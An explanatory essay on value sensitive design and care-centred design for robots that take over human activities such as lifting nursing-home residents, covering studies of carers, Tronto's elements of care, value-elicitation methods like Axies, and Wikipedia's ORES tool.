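# Designing for human values when AI replaces human activity, and measuring how those values change

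## What values, practices and value sensitive design are

In value sensitive design, designers ask throughout development what the people affected by a technology care about, and build it with the answers in mind. Batya Friedman and colleagues began this approach in the 1990s, in the field of human-computer interaction. It is part of the ethics of technology, as is research on how values change once a new machine is in use. Both become harder when the machine does something people used to do, because people involved in activities such as nursing, farming or teaching usually get more from them than a product.

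Lifting residents in nursing homes is an example. Staff move them between bed, wheelchair and toilet many times a day, which hurts the workers' backs. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home where over 80% of the care workers reported back pain, and watched them try a lifting robot named Hug. Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that the staff rejected it, perhaps more than any other robot on trial there. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one objected to moving old people around "like a piece of luggage".

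Elsewhere the same device did well. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) reports that carers with more than two years' practice used Hug for 60 of 62 transfers, and concludes that carers under less physical strain are better able to talk to residents. The figure is a poor guide to how a typical home would take to the device, because three residents in the unit used it and the researchers had picked a home that had stuck with it. These carers seem to have gained something beyond the labour saved, whereas the other group thought the device had taken away more than labour. We need to define a few terms to describe those gains and losses.

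### Values and their neighbours

A value is a lasting, general belief about what is good or desirable. Steinert (2023) reports in *Psychology and Value* that the psychologist Milton Rokeach defined it similarly in 1973, as an enduring belief that some way of acting, or some state of life, is preferable to its opposite. Schwartz (2022), whose theory is now the most widely used in psychology, adds that values involve feelings, serve as standards for judgement, and are not limited to particular actions and situations. This generality separates values from most of the things people confuse with them.

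Take a carer who refuses to use Hug. Choosing hands over the machine this morning is a preference. The carer's low opinion of Hug is an attitude, a judgement about one object. If the home requires two people to lift any heavy resident, that is a norm, which prescribes conduct in one kind of situation. Getting a resident to the toilet before lunch is a goal. Respect for old people is the value. It can stand behind all of these, and behind the way the carer talks at mealtimes, and the carer never gets it over and done with. Kurt Lewin, another psychologist whom Steinert discusses, made the same point about fairness: people do not try to reach it, it guides what they do. (The vocabulary is untidy. Schwartz also describes values as goals, meaning very broad ones.)

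A person can have a preference and wish they did not have it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette and wants not to want it. Some philosophers would say that the second desire reflects the smoker's values. But such second-order desires can be unethical too, and van de Poel leans towards treating values as beliefs about what is good, as most psychologists do.

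### Personal, societal and moral values

Psychologists usually treat values as part of an individual's personality. Rokeach pictured beliefs about oneself at the centre, values in the next layer, and attitudes further out. In his theory, everyone has the same 36 values but ranks them differently. Eighteen are desirable end states, such as self-respect, and 18 are ways of behaving, such as politeness.

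Schwartz kept the idea of a universal set of values and arranged them in a circle. The original theory has ten basic values and the later version has nineteen. Neighbouring values, such as security and tradition, have compatible motives, while opposite values, such as tradition and hedonism, conflict. The values fall into four larger groups, with openness to change opposite conservation, and self-transcendence (concern for others) opposite self-enhancement (achievement and power). The theory predicts that when one value becomes more important to a person, its neighbours also become more important and its opposites become less so. Steinert describes several studies that found this pattern. As van de Poel notes, the theory allows the priority of existing values to change but leaves no room for new ones, which matters a good deal for technology.

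Sociologists more often use "value" to mean a group's shared expectation about what counts as good. Members who defy it can expect disapproval or a demand for reasons. The expectation persists because of what members believe about each other's beliefs, and they can be wrong. Van de Poel draws here on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who studied norms that persist although most people privately dislike them. In several countries where female genital cutting is widespread, surveys find that approval of it is much less common than the practice itself. By analogy, if values work like norms in this respect, a group could uphold a value that hardly any member holds personally. For example, each carer in a care home might welcome the lifting machine but think the others would find it disrespectful. Nothing in Wright's account suggests that this happened with Hug. Where it does happen, a confidential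 questionnaire and an afternoon observing the staff room could give different answers about what carers value, and both could be accurate.

The values a group holds, called societal values, are not necessarily moral values, which are those there is good moral reason to hold. Van de Poel (2024) observes in *Design for values* that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but this does not make discrimination morally valuable. A designer who builds in whatever people care about may therefore build in a prejudice.

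### Practices and internal goods

The carers who turned Hug away were defending a way of working that can be called a "practice", in the sense Alasdair MacIntyre gave the word in *After Virtue* (1981). A practice is a complex, cooperative human activity with its own standards for doing it well, and people who try to meet those standards gain goods they can get in no other way. MacIntyre's example is a child who learns chess in return for sweets. The sweets are an external good, because the child could get them elsewhere, and a child who plays only for sweets has every reason to cheat. Later the child may come to care about internal goods, such as the particular skill and imagination that chess demands, and cheating would then defeat the purpose of playing.

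A nurse's wage is external to the practice of nursing, while skill in reading a patient is internal to it. Lifting a patient is one chance to use that skill. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) point out in *When Should We Use Care Robots?* that a carer who lifts someone can also assess that person's physical condition, make eye contact and earn trust.

MacIntyre counted architecture and farming as practices, but not bricklaying or planting turnips. By that standard, lifting alone is not a practice either. It is part of nursing, and how much a care home loses by giving it to a machine depends on how lifting connects to the rest of nursing. MacIntyre also held that people without experience of a practice cannot judge its internal goods. If so, engineers cannot work out by themselves what lifting is worth to a carer. Wright found very little contact between the engineers running the Japanese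 robot project and the people who were to use the robots.

Writers on care robots sometimes use "practice" more broadly. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* quotes a definition by van Wynsberghe that counts non-human actors among the participants in a care practice. A robot can take part in a practice in this sense, whereas in MacIntyre's sense it can only change what the human participants do and what they get from doing it.

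### Assisting, taking over, replacing

Displacement happens when a machine takes over all or part of an activity that people used to do. It comes in degrees, so *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a set of slides on robot design, sorts care robots into enhancement, assistive and replacement types.

In the mildest cases, a machine only assists a person. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* describes two nursing facilities where staff routinely wear powered or spring-like supports, mostly while transferring residents and helping them use the toilet. The carer still does the lifting. Hug does more because it bears the resident's weight, but a carer operates it. Bischof, Graf and colleagues (2020) observed lifting devices in use and found that carers always guided the process.

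A machine takes over a task when nobody has to do it. In November 2026, *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reported the first bed-to-wheelchair transfer of a medical mannequin by a humanoid robot with no human intervention during the movement. The mannequin weighed 15 kg and the robot can carry at most about 35 kg, so most adults are still too heavy for it. To replace the whole activity, a machine would also have to notice pressure sores, calm the resident, and judge when the resident should stay in bed, which none of the lifting machines described here does.

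Miller and colleagues argue that automating the lift does not dehumanise care, because it frees carers for social and emotional connection. They may be right, but they assume that this connection happens mainly at other moments, and Wright's carers thought a good part of it happened during the lift. Wright also found that staff had to move, clean, store and update the care home's robots, and felt further from the residents as a result. The practised Hug users are evidence for Miller and colleagues' argument. A trial with a mannequin cannot settle the question, and the answer could well differ between homes.

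### Value sensitive design

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) dates value sensitive design to the mid-1990s. It has been applied to privacy in web browsers, implanted medical devices and information systems for countries recovering from mass violence. Friedman and colleagues define value more loosely than the psychologists do, as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics. They ask designers to consider direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never use it. For a lifting robot, the carer who operates it is a direct stakeholder and a resident's daughter is an indirect one. Design teams carry out three kinds of investigation, repeating and combining them as the design develops.

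Conceptual investigations are the philosophical part. The team asks who has a stake, which values are involved and what the words for those values mean. *About VSD*, the method's own web page, also tells designers to keep their personal values separate from those of stakeholders and from those the technology explicitly supports. A team that lists "dignity" as a value still has to decide what it means in the design. Amanda Sharkey, whom Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe discuss, argues that a robot may protect an old person's dignity, because it will not be rude after a long shift, and may also damage it, because it lacks compassion.

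Empirical investigations examine the people and the setting. They can use any social science method, but the choice of method affects the findings. Researchers who studied experienced Hug users timed the transfers and asked carers to rate the device's effects on physical burden, mental capacity during transfers, and communication with residents. Those questions are sensible, but they give carers no way to report that they find the device disrespectful. Wright heard that complaint after months in the building. Anyone who had surveyed only back pain would have predicted that staff would welcome the device.

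Technical investigations examine an existing system or a new design to find which values its features help or hinder. The humanoid robot is an example, although Miller and colleagues do not present it as value sensitive design. Their robot learned in simulation, by trial and error, from a numerical reward. Under a standard reward for bringing the body closer to the wheelchair, training on the longer route produced a different result in each of five runs. One carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person into the air, and another turned the body through a full circle. Only one run succeeded. Because the reward treated lifting purely as transport, the robot learned ways of moving people that no patient would accept. The team then made the reward for transport depend on the robot staying close to the body, added a rough path to follow, and chose points of contact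 for a more comfortable transfer. After these changes, every run carried the person in much the same way.

A related approach at Delft University of Technology is called "design for values". Van de Poel uses the term to cover value sensitive design, privacy-by-design and similar methods, which are all based on the premise that a technology's moral effects depend on its design as well as its use. The Delft version differs from Friedman's working definition by focusing on values of moral importance. Someone also has to ask whether there are reasons to pursue what stakeholders want, preferably in a joint deliberation, so that designers or their clients do not decide alone. The process continues after release, with monitoring for unexpected consequences and for changes in the values themselves.

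That last provision responds to a problem in the method. A design team finds out what people value at one time, usually before the machine exists, but the machine may then change what they value. The founders' own theory implies this, since Friedman and colleagues hold that people shape their tools and the tools in turn shape human experience. Van de Poel lists well-known possible examples, the contraceptive pill, which may have changed sexual morality, and mechanical ventilators, which together with transplant medicine led to the notion of brain death, but treats the causal link in such cases as still unexplained.

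The seriousness of the puzzle depends partly on what values are. Geert Hofstede, who studied national cultures, thought cultural values typically take 50 to 100 years to change unless there is an extreme outside event. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought people form their values before adulthood and mostly keep them. If either is right, a design team could rely on its interviews for quite a while. Other studies have found faster change, for example after migration or a financial crisis, and colleagues' shared expectations might change faster still.

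Suppose a care home adopts a robot that handles every transfer, and ten years later nobody on the staff has ever lifted a resident by hand. When interviewed, they say that nothing is missing. The robot may have served their values well, or, if MacIntyre is right about who can judge internal goods, they may lack the experience needed to notice a loss. The interview alone would not show which explanation is correct.

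## Analysing a practice before a machine takes over part of it

If that care home had recorded how its staff lifted residents before the robot came, the interviews could be compared with that record. Care-centred value sensitive design is a procedure for making such a record and comparing it with what happens once a robot is involved. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe proposed it in *Designing robots with care* (2012) after finding good arguments on both sides of the debate about care robots. In favour of robots, patients need care around the clock, which no human carer can give, and some carers abuse them. But with robots, carers might lose their skills and the standard of care might fall. She did not think anyone could settle the debate for care robots as a whole.

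Van Wynsberghe's method is a version of value sensitive design that specifies which values to promote. She takes these values from care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships and the needs of particular people instead of from general principles. In 2016 she described her version as an answer to critics who had complained that the original gives designers no moral basis for choosing values.

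### Five components and four elements

The political scientist Joan Tronto divided care into four stages and attached a moral element to each. First, someone notices a need, which takes attentiveness. Someone then takes responsibility for meeting it, and someone does the work, which takes competence. Finally, the person who receives the care responds to it. Tronto called this last element responsiveness. Van Wynsberghe calls it reciprocity, to stress that both sides take part.

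*Engaging Robots as Nursing Partners in Caring* (Schoenhofer, van Wynsberghe and Boykin, 2019), an article for nurses, explains what attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity require. Attentiveness is awareness of the patient's needs. Responsibility requires a moral agent, someone who can answer for what goes wrong. Competence means providing care well, which depends on resources as well as skill. A carer shows reciprocity by watching how the patient changes and letting the patient's preferences shape what happens next.

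These elements are the last of five components a designer has to describe, after the context, the practice, the actors and the type of robot. Van Wynsberghe's slides *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, which sort robots into enhancement, assistive and replacement types, explain why the other components matter. A value's meaning and weight change between a hospital, a nursing home and a private house, and between lifting and feeding. The actors include objects. When a nurse baths a patient in bed, the curtain provides privacy, the water temperature and the force of the nurse's hands show competence, and the conversation prepares the patient for being touched. The trust the two build carries over into other practices, because a patient who trusts the nurse is more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take the medicine.

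The designer first describes the current practice and how the four elements appear in it, then the robot and its capabilities, and finally the practice with the robot among the actors. For an existing robot, this gives a before-and-after comparison. For a robot that hasn't been built, the team starts from a problem in the practice, thinks up several prototypes and makes the same comparison for each until one supports the elements well enough. It helps to start early, when the team can still reconsider how much the robot does by itself, because late in development it may be able to make only small changes to hardware or software.

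### The lifting case

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe give two descriptions of a nurse lifting a patient into a wheelchair. The goal-directed description covers the transport, which means raising the patient safely, at a suitable angle, speed and force, and setting them down in the wheelchair. The practice-oriented description adds the checking, eye contact and trust-building that go on while the patient is vulnerable. Both are accurate, but a designer who has only the goal-directed description will look only for safety and efficiency.

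Van Wynsberghe's worked example starts from a nursing home that already uses a mechanical lift, which the nurse operates by remote control. She then considers two Japanese machines. RI-MAN, from the research institute Riken, is a robot that lifts the patient autonomously. HAL, from the company Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that the nurse wears and that takes part of the patient's weight.

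| Element | Ordinary lift, steered by the nurse | RI-MAN, lifting alone | HAL, worn by the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse may be watching the remote control instead of the patient | Passes to the robot; no human touch or eye contact | Nurse and patient share it |
| Responsibility | Nurse and lift share it; the patient trusts the lift because of the nurse and the institution | Passes to the robot, which the patient now has to trust | Nurse and device share it |
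| Competence | The lift handles angle, speed and duration, and nothing social | Passes to the robot | The nurse masters the device, which does part of the work |
| Reciprocity | The nurse is present and decides whether and when to lift | Passes to the robot | Nurse and patient share it |

An element of care may not survive being passed to the robot. If responsibility requires a moral agent, RI-MAN cannot have it, and van Wynsberghe doubts that any robot could. Responsibility would then fall to the care home or the manufacturer, or to neither. Attentiveness and reciprocity would survive only to the extent that the robot's sensors detect a patient's fear and its program responds to it. RI-MAN can most plausibly preserve the physical half of competence. Van Wynsberghe also worries that a patient who has learned to trust the robot may not trust the nurse to provide other care afterwards.

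With HAL, all four elements remain because the nurse is still holding the patient, and only the skill changes. The steered lift falls in between because the nurse keeps responsibility and can stop when the patient objects, but touch and eye contact are at risk. Van Wynsberghe concludes that HAL is ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, and she allows that RI-MAN may be acceptable in private homes.

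Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would let a person who needs lifting in a private home choose between a robot and a human carer. They argue that for some people lifting is only a way of getting from one place to another. Such a person may reasonably choose a machine over a kind human helper because it lets them move when they like, while another may want the human contact. The two think individual preference cannot decide everything in a nursing home, where many people depend on shared rules and staff. They also warn that once an institution has bought the robots, economic pressure may take away the choice of a human carer unless somebody protects it.

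In their other example, the parts of the activity are easier to separate. Nurses on children's cancer wards collect urine samples to test for toxins from chemotherapy. These toxins can pass through the skin, and the nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Taking the sample puts the nurse at risk and adds little to the relationship with the child. In van Wynsberghe's design, a robot collects the urine from the toilet or waste bin, but only after the nurse confirms that they are present. It then reports back to the nurse, who decides where the sample goes. The nurse stays responsible and keeps in contact with the patient. Lifting a patient cannot be divided as neatly, because the nurse is also observing the patient during the lift.

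### What carers do while a machine lifts

The mechanical lift in that example looks rather cold, with the patient high in the air and the nurse busy with the remote. *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies and its Implications for Human-Robot-Interaction*, by Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues, gives a warmer picture of similar machines. Four members of their team observed or worked in a care home in Weimar, Germany, one of them as an intern for two months. They could not film residents, so they filmed two care workers lifting four of the researchers for about 90 minutes. The care workers used a battery-powered sling lift, an electric standing aid and a simple turning frame.

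Just before the sling lifted each of the four researchers off the bed, the carer said "So!" and announced that it was going up, in the same tone the team had heard carers use with residents. Carers use this tone to spare people the fright of suddenly leaving the mattress. The sling often made one resident with dementia scream and cry, and on some days the carers could calm her by explaining every step beforehand. One researcher felt slightly sick when the standing aid moved backwards towards a wheelchair that was out of sight, and learned from this why warnings matter.

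The video also showed small movements that the carers made almost in passing. As the sling came down over the bed, they put their arms under the person's feet so that the legs could slide out straight. They lifted the feet clear of the footrest when the person was over the wheelchair. They held frightened residents by the hand or touched them on the shoulder. The carers said that residents become anxious when they can tell that a worker is unsure of the machine.

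So residents can still receive attentive care during a mechanical lift if a carer provides it, and part of what looks like the machine's competence is the carer's. Without the carer's arm under the feet, a resident may end up stuck with the knees in the air. Hornecker and colleagues conclude that engineers should design for the carer, the resident and the machine together, not for one robot with one person. They studied a single home, and their most detailed observations were of healthy adults, lifted by carers who knew they were being filmed, though field notes from ordinary shifts record the same announcements. A robot that lifts alone would also have to warn and support the resident, or residents would go without that help. A humanoid robot moved a mannequin into a wheelchair in 2026, but that did not show whether it could warn a person.

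### Tests with carers, robots and engineers

Philosophers discussed van Wynsberghe's method for more than a decade before many people tried it. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports a study by Austrian researchers who knew of no earlier empirical study that had followed the method. They interviewed six care workers, three from a care home and three who visit people in their own homes. They then held three workshops, each with one care worker and one resident, using cards based on the method's components. In all, seven workers and three residents took part. The researchers wanted participants to say for themselves what good care was, so they did not start from Tronto's four elements.

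They drew five themes from the answers: trust that grows with time and routine, negotiation between workers, residents and relatives, emotional care that goes in both directions, workers' care for themselves, and the role of equipment and records. Much of this fits Tronto's elements. One client was ashamed of her wound and let only one worker treat it, because she trusted nobody else. But the workers also thought they could not care well unless they kept their private troubles out of work, kept work out of their private lives, and refused to let clients shout at them. This care for themselves has no obvious place among Tronto's four elements, which measure how well a carer meets somebody else's needs.

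The workers were glad to have their lifting device. One said that even fifty people could not get some residents out of bed without it, and another pointed out that it protects both residents and staff from injury. Their reaction was very different from that of the Japanese carers who rejected Hug, which suggests designers should not assume that carers everywhere will feel a machine comes between them and the resident.

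The researchers wrote six short fictional scenes instead of building a robot. In one, a robot announces that a pain assessment is due, in front of a resident who hates talking about her arthritis. The nurse had forgotten the assessment, but she knows the resident well enough to skip it and suggest hand exercises. The study is decent evidence that the method helps designers learn about a practice, but whether they would then build a better robot is still open. Only three residents took part, none of them with moderate or severe dementia, so the findings mostly reflect the workers' views.

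*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviews 18 studies, published between 2006 and 2022, of humanoid robots that people have used in residential care. It sorts the findings under Tronto's four elements. These robots mostly talk, play music or lead exercises, and none of the studies was about lifting.

The robots did badly on attentiveness. One man told a robot he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong dose of medicine, and its answer did not address his worry. Carers had to notice such moments and step in. The robots also could not take responsibility for care, and several made more work for carers, some of whom compared a robot to an extra patient with dementia. Activities with a small robot called Zora needed one carer to operate it and another to look after the residents, but many homes had only one carer free.

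The findings on competence were mixed. A robot that monitored safety at night left carers less tired, and the humanoid Pepper helped staff who were not good at organising activities to offer more of them. But carers who took residents for group walks with a robot had to keep to its programmed route and speed, which they would normally have adjusted to how the residents were that day. Wright, the anthropologist who saw carers reject Hug, argued that Pepper's standard routines took away skills carers had used to plan their own. Responsiveness came from people. In one study, the carers designed games for the robot themselves, and these were better received than the researchers' games.

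Yuan and colleagues left out any finding that did not fit one of the four elements, so their review cannot show whether the list is incomplete. Their search also ended in March 2022, before chatbots based on large language models were widely used. Newer robots may therefore no longer fail whenever a resident departs from the script. In another of the studies, carers had to push a heavy robot from room to room, a problem that better conversation would not solve.

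Engineers have a different difficulty with the method, which is turning it into a working machine. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, an engineering thesis from Delft, Landuyt (2026) thinks they are willing but lack the tools. Landuyt joined a robotics company that was developing a navigation module to help Tiago, a mobile robot, keep a suitable distance from people and respond to social cues. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups meant different things by the same care values. Landuyt drew up a hierarchy that translates each value into technical constraints.

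Programming the robot exposed a gap in the original method, which leaves out technical development. Engineers settle many of the trade-offs during that work, often by leaving a default unchanged, so Landuyt added a stage in which they record these choices as ethical decisions. Finally, 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compared versions of the robot's behaviour, and they judged identical behaviour differently depending on the care setting. This fits van Wynsberghe's view that context changes what a value means, and it is a problem for a company that wants to sell the same robot to everybody. The participating engineers said the tools helped them put what they already partly knew into a formal process. That is encouraging, but it comes from one company's work on one module, for a robot that drives past people without lifting them, and we can learn little from it about whether anyone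 received better care.

### Bad habits

A designer who compares care with a robot to care without one might treat the existing practice as the standard. If the staff hurry residents or talk over their heads, a robot that disrupts these habits could then seem to make care worse.

Van Wynsberghe can reply that Tronto's elements are the standard, and that existing practice can fail to meet it. Her thesis accepts that current care often falls short of the ideal and that a human presence does not guarantee it. Schoenhofer and colleagues make the same point about carers. The method judges carers by how well they provide care, because a person can be present and still be negligent or abusive. In the lifting case, the ordinary lift scores poorly on attentiveness, and HAL improves on it. However, this result depends on the practice HAL is compared with. In a home where carers still lift by hand, there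 would be no remote-controlled lift for HAL to improve on, and the main argument for it would be that it protects carers' backs.

The reply is weaker where people disagree about whether a habit is bad. One of the Austrian care workers described coaxing a resident with dementia, who had refused to eat, into trying a spoonful or two. Tronto's elements support reading this either as attentiveness to a need or as a failure to take no for an answer. A practice can also do well on all four elements while wearing out the carer. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* sets out to extend the method to address this problem. Van Wynsberghe mentions carers' needs in her verdict on HAL, but as an extra consideration alongside the elements. A designer who does not want to preserve poor working conditions would do better to put carers' wellbeing on the list from the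 start.

### Activities that are not care

The other worry is that the method may not be useful outside care. In 2016 van Wynsberghe set two conditions for using it. The practice must respond to another's need, meaning something they cannot survive or be well without, and the one in need must take part intentionally. A robot bartender fails the first condition because a beer is not a need in this sense. Weeding, vacuuming and assembly-line work fail the second because plants, floors and machine parts do not act intentionally. A milking robot meets both, because the cow needs relief from a swollen udder and walks up to the robot to get it.

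Van Wynsberghe accepts that infants and people in a coma cannot interact in the way the second condition requires, but insists that they need and deserve care. Read strictly, the condition would exclude bathing a comatose patient, and might exclude lifting some of the Weimar residents with advanced dementia, even though the carers' voices and hands seemed to matter a great deal to them. It would be better to treat reciprocity as something to aim for wherever the person is capable of it, though van Wynsberghe would then need another reason for excluding the tomato plants.

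Van Wynsberghe's conditions show where her method stops applying, but they give little help to someone designing for an activity outside those limits. A mathematician who proves a theorem, for example, is not usually meeting anyone's need in her sense and has no patient to be attentive to. The three steps would still work, because anyone can describe a practice before and after a machine joins it, but the designer would lack the list of values. Van Wynsberghe (2013) says in *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* that designers can adjust the approach to other contexts, and she later allowed that value sensitive design could rest on a different ethical theory.

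The distinction between goal-directed and practice-oriented activities partly fills the gap. Santoni de Sio and colleagues first used it in a debate about performance-enhancing technologies, and it applies to sport, driving and reading novels as well as nursing. Most people drive to get somewhere, but a runner who took a taxi to the finishing line would miss the point of the race. Similarly, someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true loses nothing when a machine proves it, but a person who wanted to work out why it is true may lose a lot. A designer can sort goods this way only after someone has identified them, and on MacIntyre's view that person must have done the mathematics.

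## Finding out what people value in the activity

Most designers have never proved a theorem or nursed a patient, so they depend on people who have. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what those people value. It includes watching them work, but *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that different values can lead to the same behaviour. A carer who doesn't use the lifting machine may be showing respect for the resident or may be in a hurry. Designers therefore also have to ask people what they value, which they can do in several ways.

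| Method | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder analysis | A proposed technology and its setting | The team lists everyone it could affect, and how | Direct and indirect stakeholders, with likely benefits and harms |
| Value source analysis | The aims of the project and the views of designers and stakeholders | The team keeps these apart and compares them | A record of who holds which value, and where they clash |
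| Value-oriented interview | Questions about a feature or a conflict | Stakeholders give a judgement and their reasons | Values, with the reasoning behind them |
| Value scenario | A technology in wide, long-term use | Designers or stakeholders write a story about it | Values and side effects that the story brings up |
| Participatory design fiction | An unfinished story about a future machine | Participants finish the story | Choices and consequences, from which researchers infer values |
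| Prompts from ethical theories | A product idea and a question from each theory | Participants answer every question | A long list of harms, benefits and related values |
| Axies | A large collection of written opinions | Software selects opinions and people name the values behind them | A list of values specific to one context |

### Whom to ask and what to ask them

Friedman and colleagues want designers to give reasons for including or leaving out a group in a stakeholder analysis. They cite a phone app for bus passengers, where the analysis identified the drivers as important indirect stakeholders. In another team's study of apps that let parents monitor teenagers, participants first played the role of a parent whose child used the app, then of a parent whose child had a friend who used it.

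Value source analysis helps designers notice when they are mistaking their own opinions for other people's. The developers of a simulation for planning land use and transport leaned towards protecting the environment, but they had promised that the project would treat economic development and other concerns even-handedly. They set up regular design reviews to make sure that it did.

In a value-oriented interview, the interviewer typically asks whether it is all right or not all right for a technology to do something, and then why. If two values conflict, the interviewer can describe two people who would resolve the conflict differently and ask whose view is closer to the participant's. Varying one detail at a time also helps. Researchers studying online public records asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, by city, by neighbourhood, and so on down to a person's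 full name. Questions about lifting could likewise range from the machine doing one transfer a week to doing every transfer, and a carer might well accept it up to some point and then object.

### Stories and theories as prompts

Questions about a machine that nobody has used are abstract, and a story makes them easier to answer. Value scenarios extend the user stories of software design to cover widespread use, later effects and people who never use the product. Researchers studying the apps for parents wrote scenarios before approaching stakeholders. Another team asked homeless young people to write scenarios about mobile phones and safety, and learned from them what the young people considered important.

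In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) asked six volunteers to complete a deliberately unfinished story, in interviews or in writing. In the story, two parents who are going back to work order a robot nanny from a website. They copy their friends' specifications and have started to personalise them when the story stops. A group workshop invented the options the shop would offer. The interviews were better at bringing out the reasons for a choice, while the written versions said more about what happened afterwards. The values included trust and accountability, which are on most general lists of values, as well as family tradition and the child's social development, which are more specific to childcare. Participants differed widely over how much autonomy and privacy they wanted.

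Another story asked how an apple orchard owner should choose between robot pickers and migrant workers. Participants rejected the choice, and one proposal was to hire people to pick the most expensive varieties and use robots for the others. This result is useful for anyone designing a replacement because a survey offering only the two options would have missed it. The study demonstrates the technique, but it had so few volunteers that we can learn little from it about what parents or fruit growers in general value.

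*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* reports a larger experiment in Vienna that used ethical theories as prompts. In it, 71 master's students in information systems each analysed one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear, or a real start-up's platform for seeing a doctor by video. For utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, the students were asked to name every consequence they could imagine from widespread use of the product. For virtue ethics, they were asked how the product would affect people's character. For deontology, the ethics of duty, they named personal maxims that they would want as universal laws and said whether the product would foster or harm those maxims.

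The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. Two coders sorted these into 41 instrumental values (such as ease of use), 25 intrinsic values (such as equality) and 47 virtues. Students gave 583 of these ideas in response to the question about consequences, 386 to the one about character and 295 to the one about maxims, but each question led to between 74 and 79 different values. Answers to the character question alone included 44 of the 47 virtues. Some students worried, for example, that a child with a digital companion always at hand would lose courage. In response to the question about maxims, students raised freedom, equality and a fear of losing human contact.

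These numbers show that different questions find different values. They don't show how much the philosophy contributed, because every student used all three theories, leaving no comparison group without one. The students were also much better at thinking about individuals than about society, which accounted for only 10.5% of the ideas, and they came up with just one environmental value. They were guessing what other people value, too. They could work out that an app might make couriers more punctual, but couriers would know better whether they value something in the riding itself.

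### Axies

Software can help when thousands of people have already written down what they think. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues developed Axies (*What values should an agent align with?*, 2022), a method in which a few people read a selection of these opinions and name the values behind them. They tried it on two Dutch consultations from spring 2020, in which residents chose among policies and could explain their choices. The consultation on lifting Covid-19 restrictions produced 59,461 opinions, and the one on renewable energy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân produced 3,221.

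Nobody wants to read 59,461 opinions, so the software picks them. A language model turns each opinion into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. A value *v* has a name *n* and some keywords *k*, and its vector is

$$M(v)=\frac{M(n)+\sum_k M(k)}{\lVert M(n)+\sum_k M(k)\rVert}$$

where *M* is the model's vector for a word or sentence. In other words, the software adds up the vectors for the name and the keywords and scales the result to length one. It can then measure how close a value is to an opinion by the angle between their vectors.

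Each reader first works alone. The software shows the opinion that is farthest from everything the group has already seen and from the values this reader has already noted, so that unusual views come up early. The reader names the value behind the opinion or improves an earlier entry, and stops when new opinions no longer change the list. This individual step took a little over an hour. The group then meets to combine its lists. The software presents the two most similar values, and the members decide whether to merge them, reword them or leave them unchanged. Finally, they write a goal for each value that explains what holding it means in this context. The meetings lasted between 105 and 120 minutes.

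The energy lists included landscape preservation, energy independence and benefits to the region, which are more specific than any of Schwartz's ten basic values. Two graduate students with a policy background rated how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' views on each value. They were not told which list each value came from. In each context, they rated the values found there well above both Schwartz's and those from the other context. Liscio and colleagues also had 72 crowd workers label opinions using the lists, and concluded that the specific values suited this task better than Schwartz's and that the results did not depend on which group had made the list.

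This is good evidence that a general questionnaire misses things a policymaker would want to know. But all six readers were researchers working on values, so other groups might agree less. Some of the entries, such as "distrust" and "inevitability", are also hardly beliefs about what is good. A later paper, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), addresses the next step, estimating how each individual ranks the values on such a list.

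A team using Axies in a care home would need text written by the carers, and would find only the values reflected in it. Records of chatbot conversations provide far more text but have the same limitation. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 2,483 different human values in real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, counting only those that people stated explicitly, and found none in 54.9% of the conversations. People had come for help with a task and weren't being asked what they valued in it.

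### Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia editors have long checked each other's edits, and software has done some of this work for years. Earlier automated tools were quick to reverse newcomers' first edits, and many of the newcomers left. In *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied ORES, a later system that uses machine learning to predict the quality of edits and articles. Other tools use its predictions, for example to point editors to likely vandalism.

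The team interviewed 16 people by phone or video: seven editors, two volunteer developers, two outside researchers, and five people who had helped build ORES or worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. They drew five shared values from the transcripts: tools should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave the final judgement to people, suit different ways of working, encourage a wide range of editors, and help the community decide which people and algorithms to trust.

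Interviewees also described what goes wrong when a tool ignores these values. The editing tool Huggle made it easy to reverse a bad edit but awkward to repair one, so editors often threw out changes that were nearly good. On Spanish Wikipedia, a developer built a bot that reversed edits automatically. About three in four of the edits it picked out were not vandalism, and the community could not switch it off for weeks.

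Smith and colleagues found conflicts between values but, to their surprise, no obvious conflict between different groups of people. For example, reversing edits quickly saves work but discourages people who meant well, and one developer suggested that some reversals could wait an hour or even a day. Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, kept editors' past warnings out of its predictions because he did not want to judge people by their records. He thought this might nearly double the number of edits that reviewers had to check.

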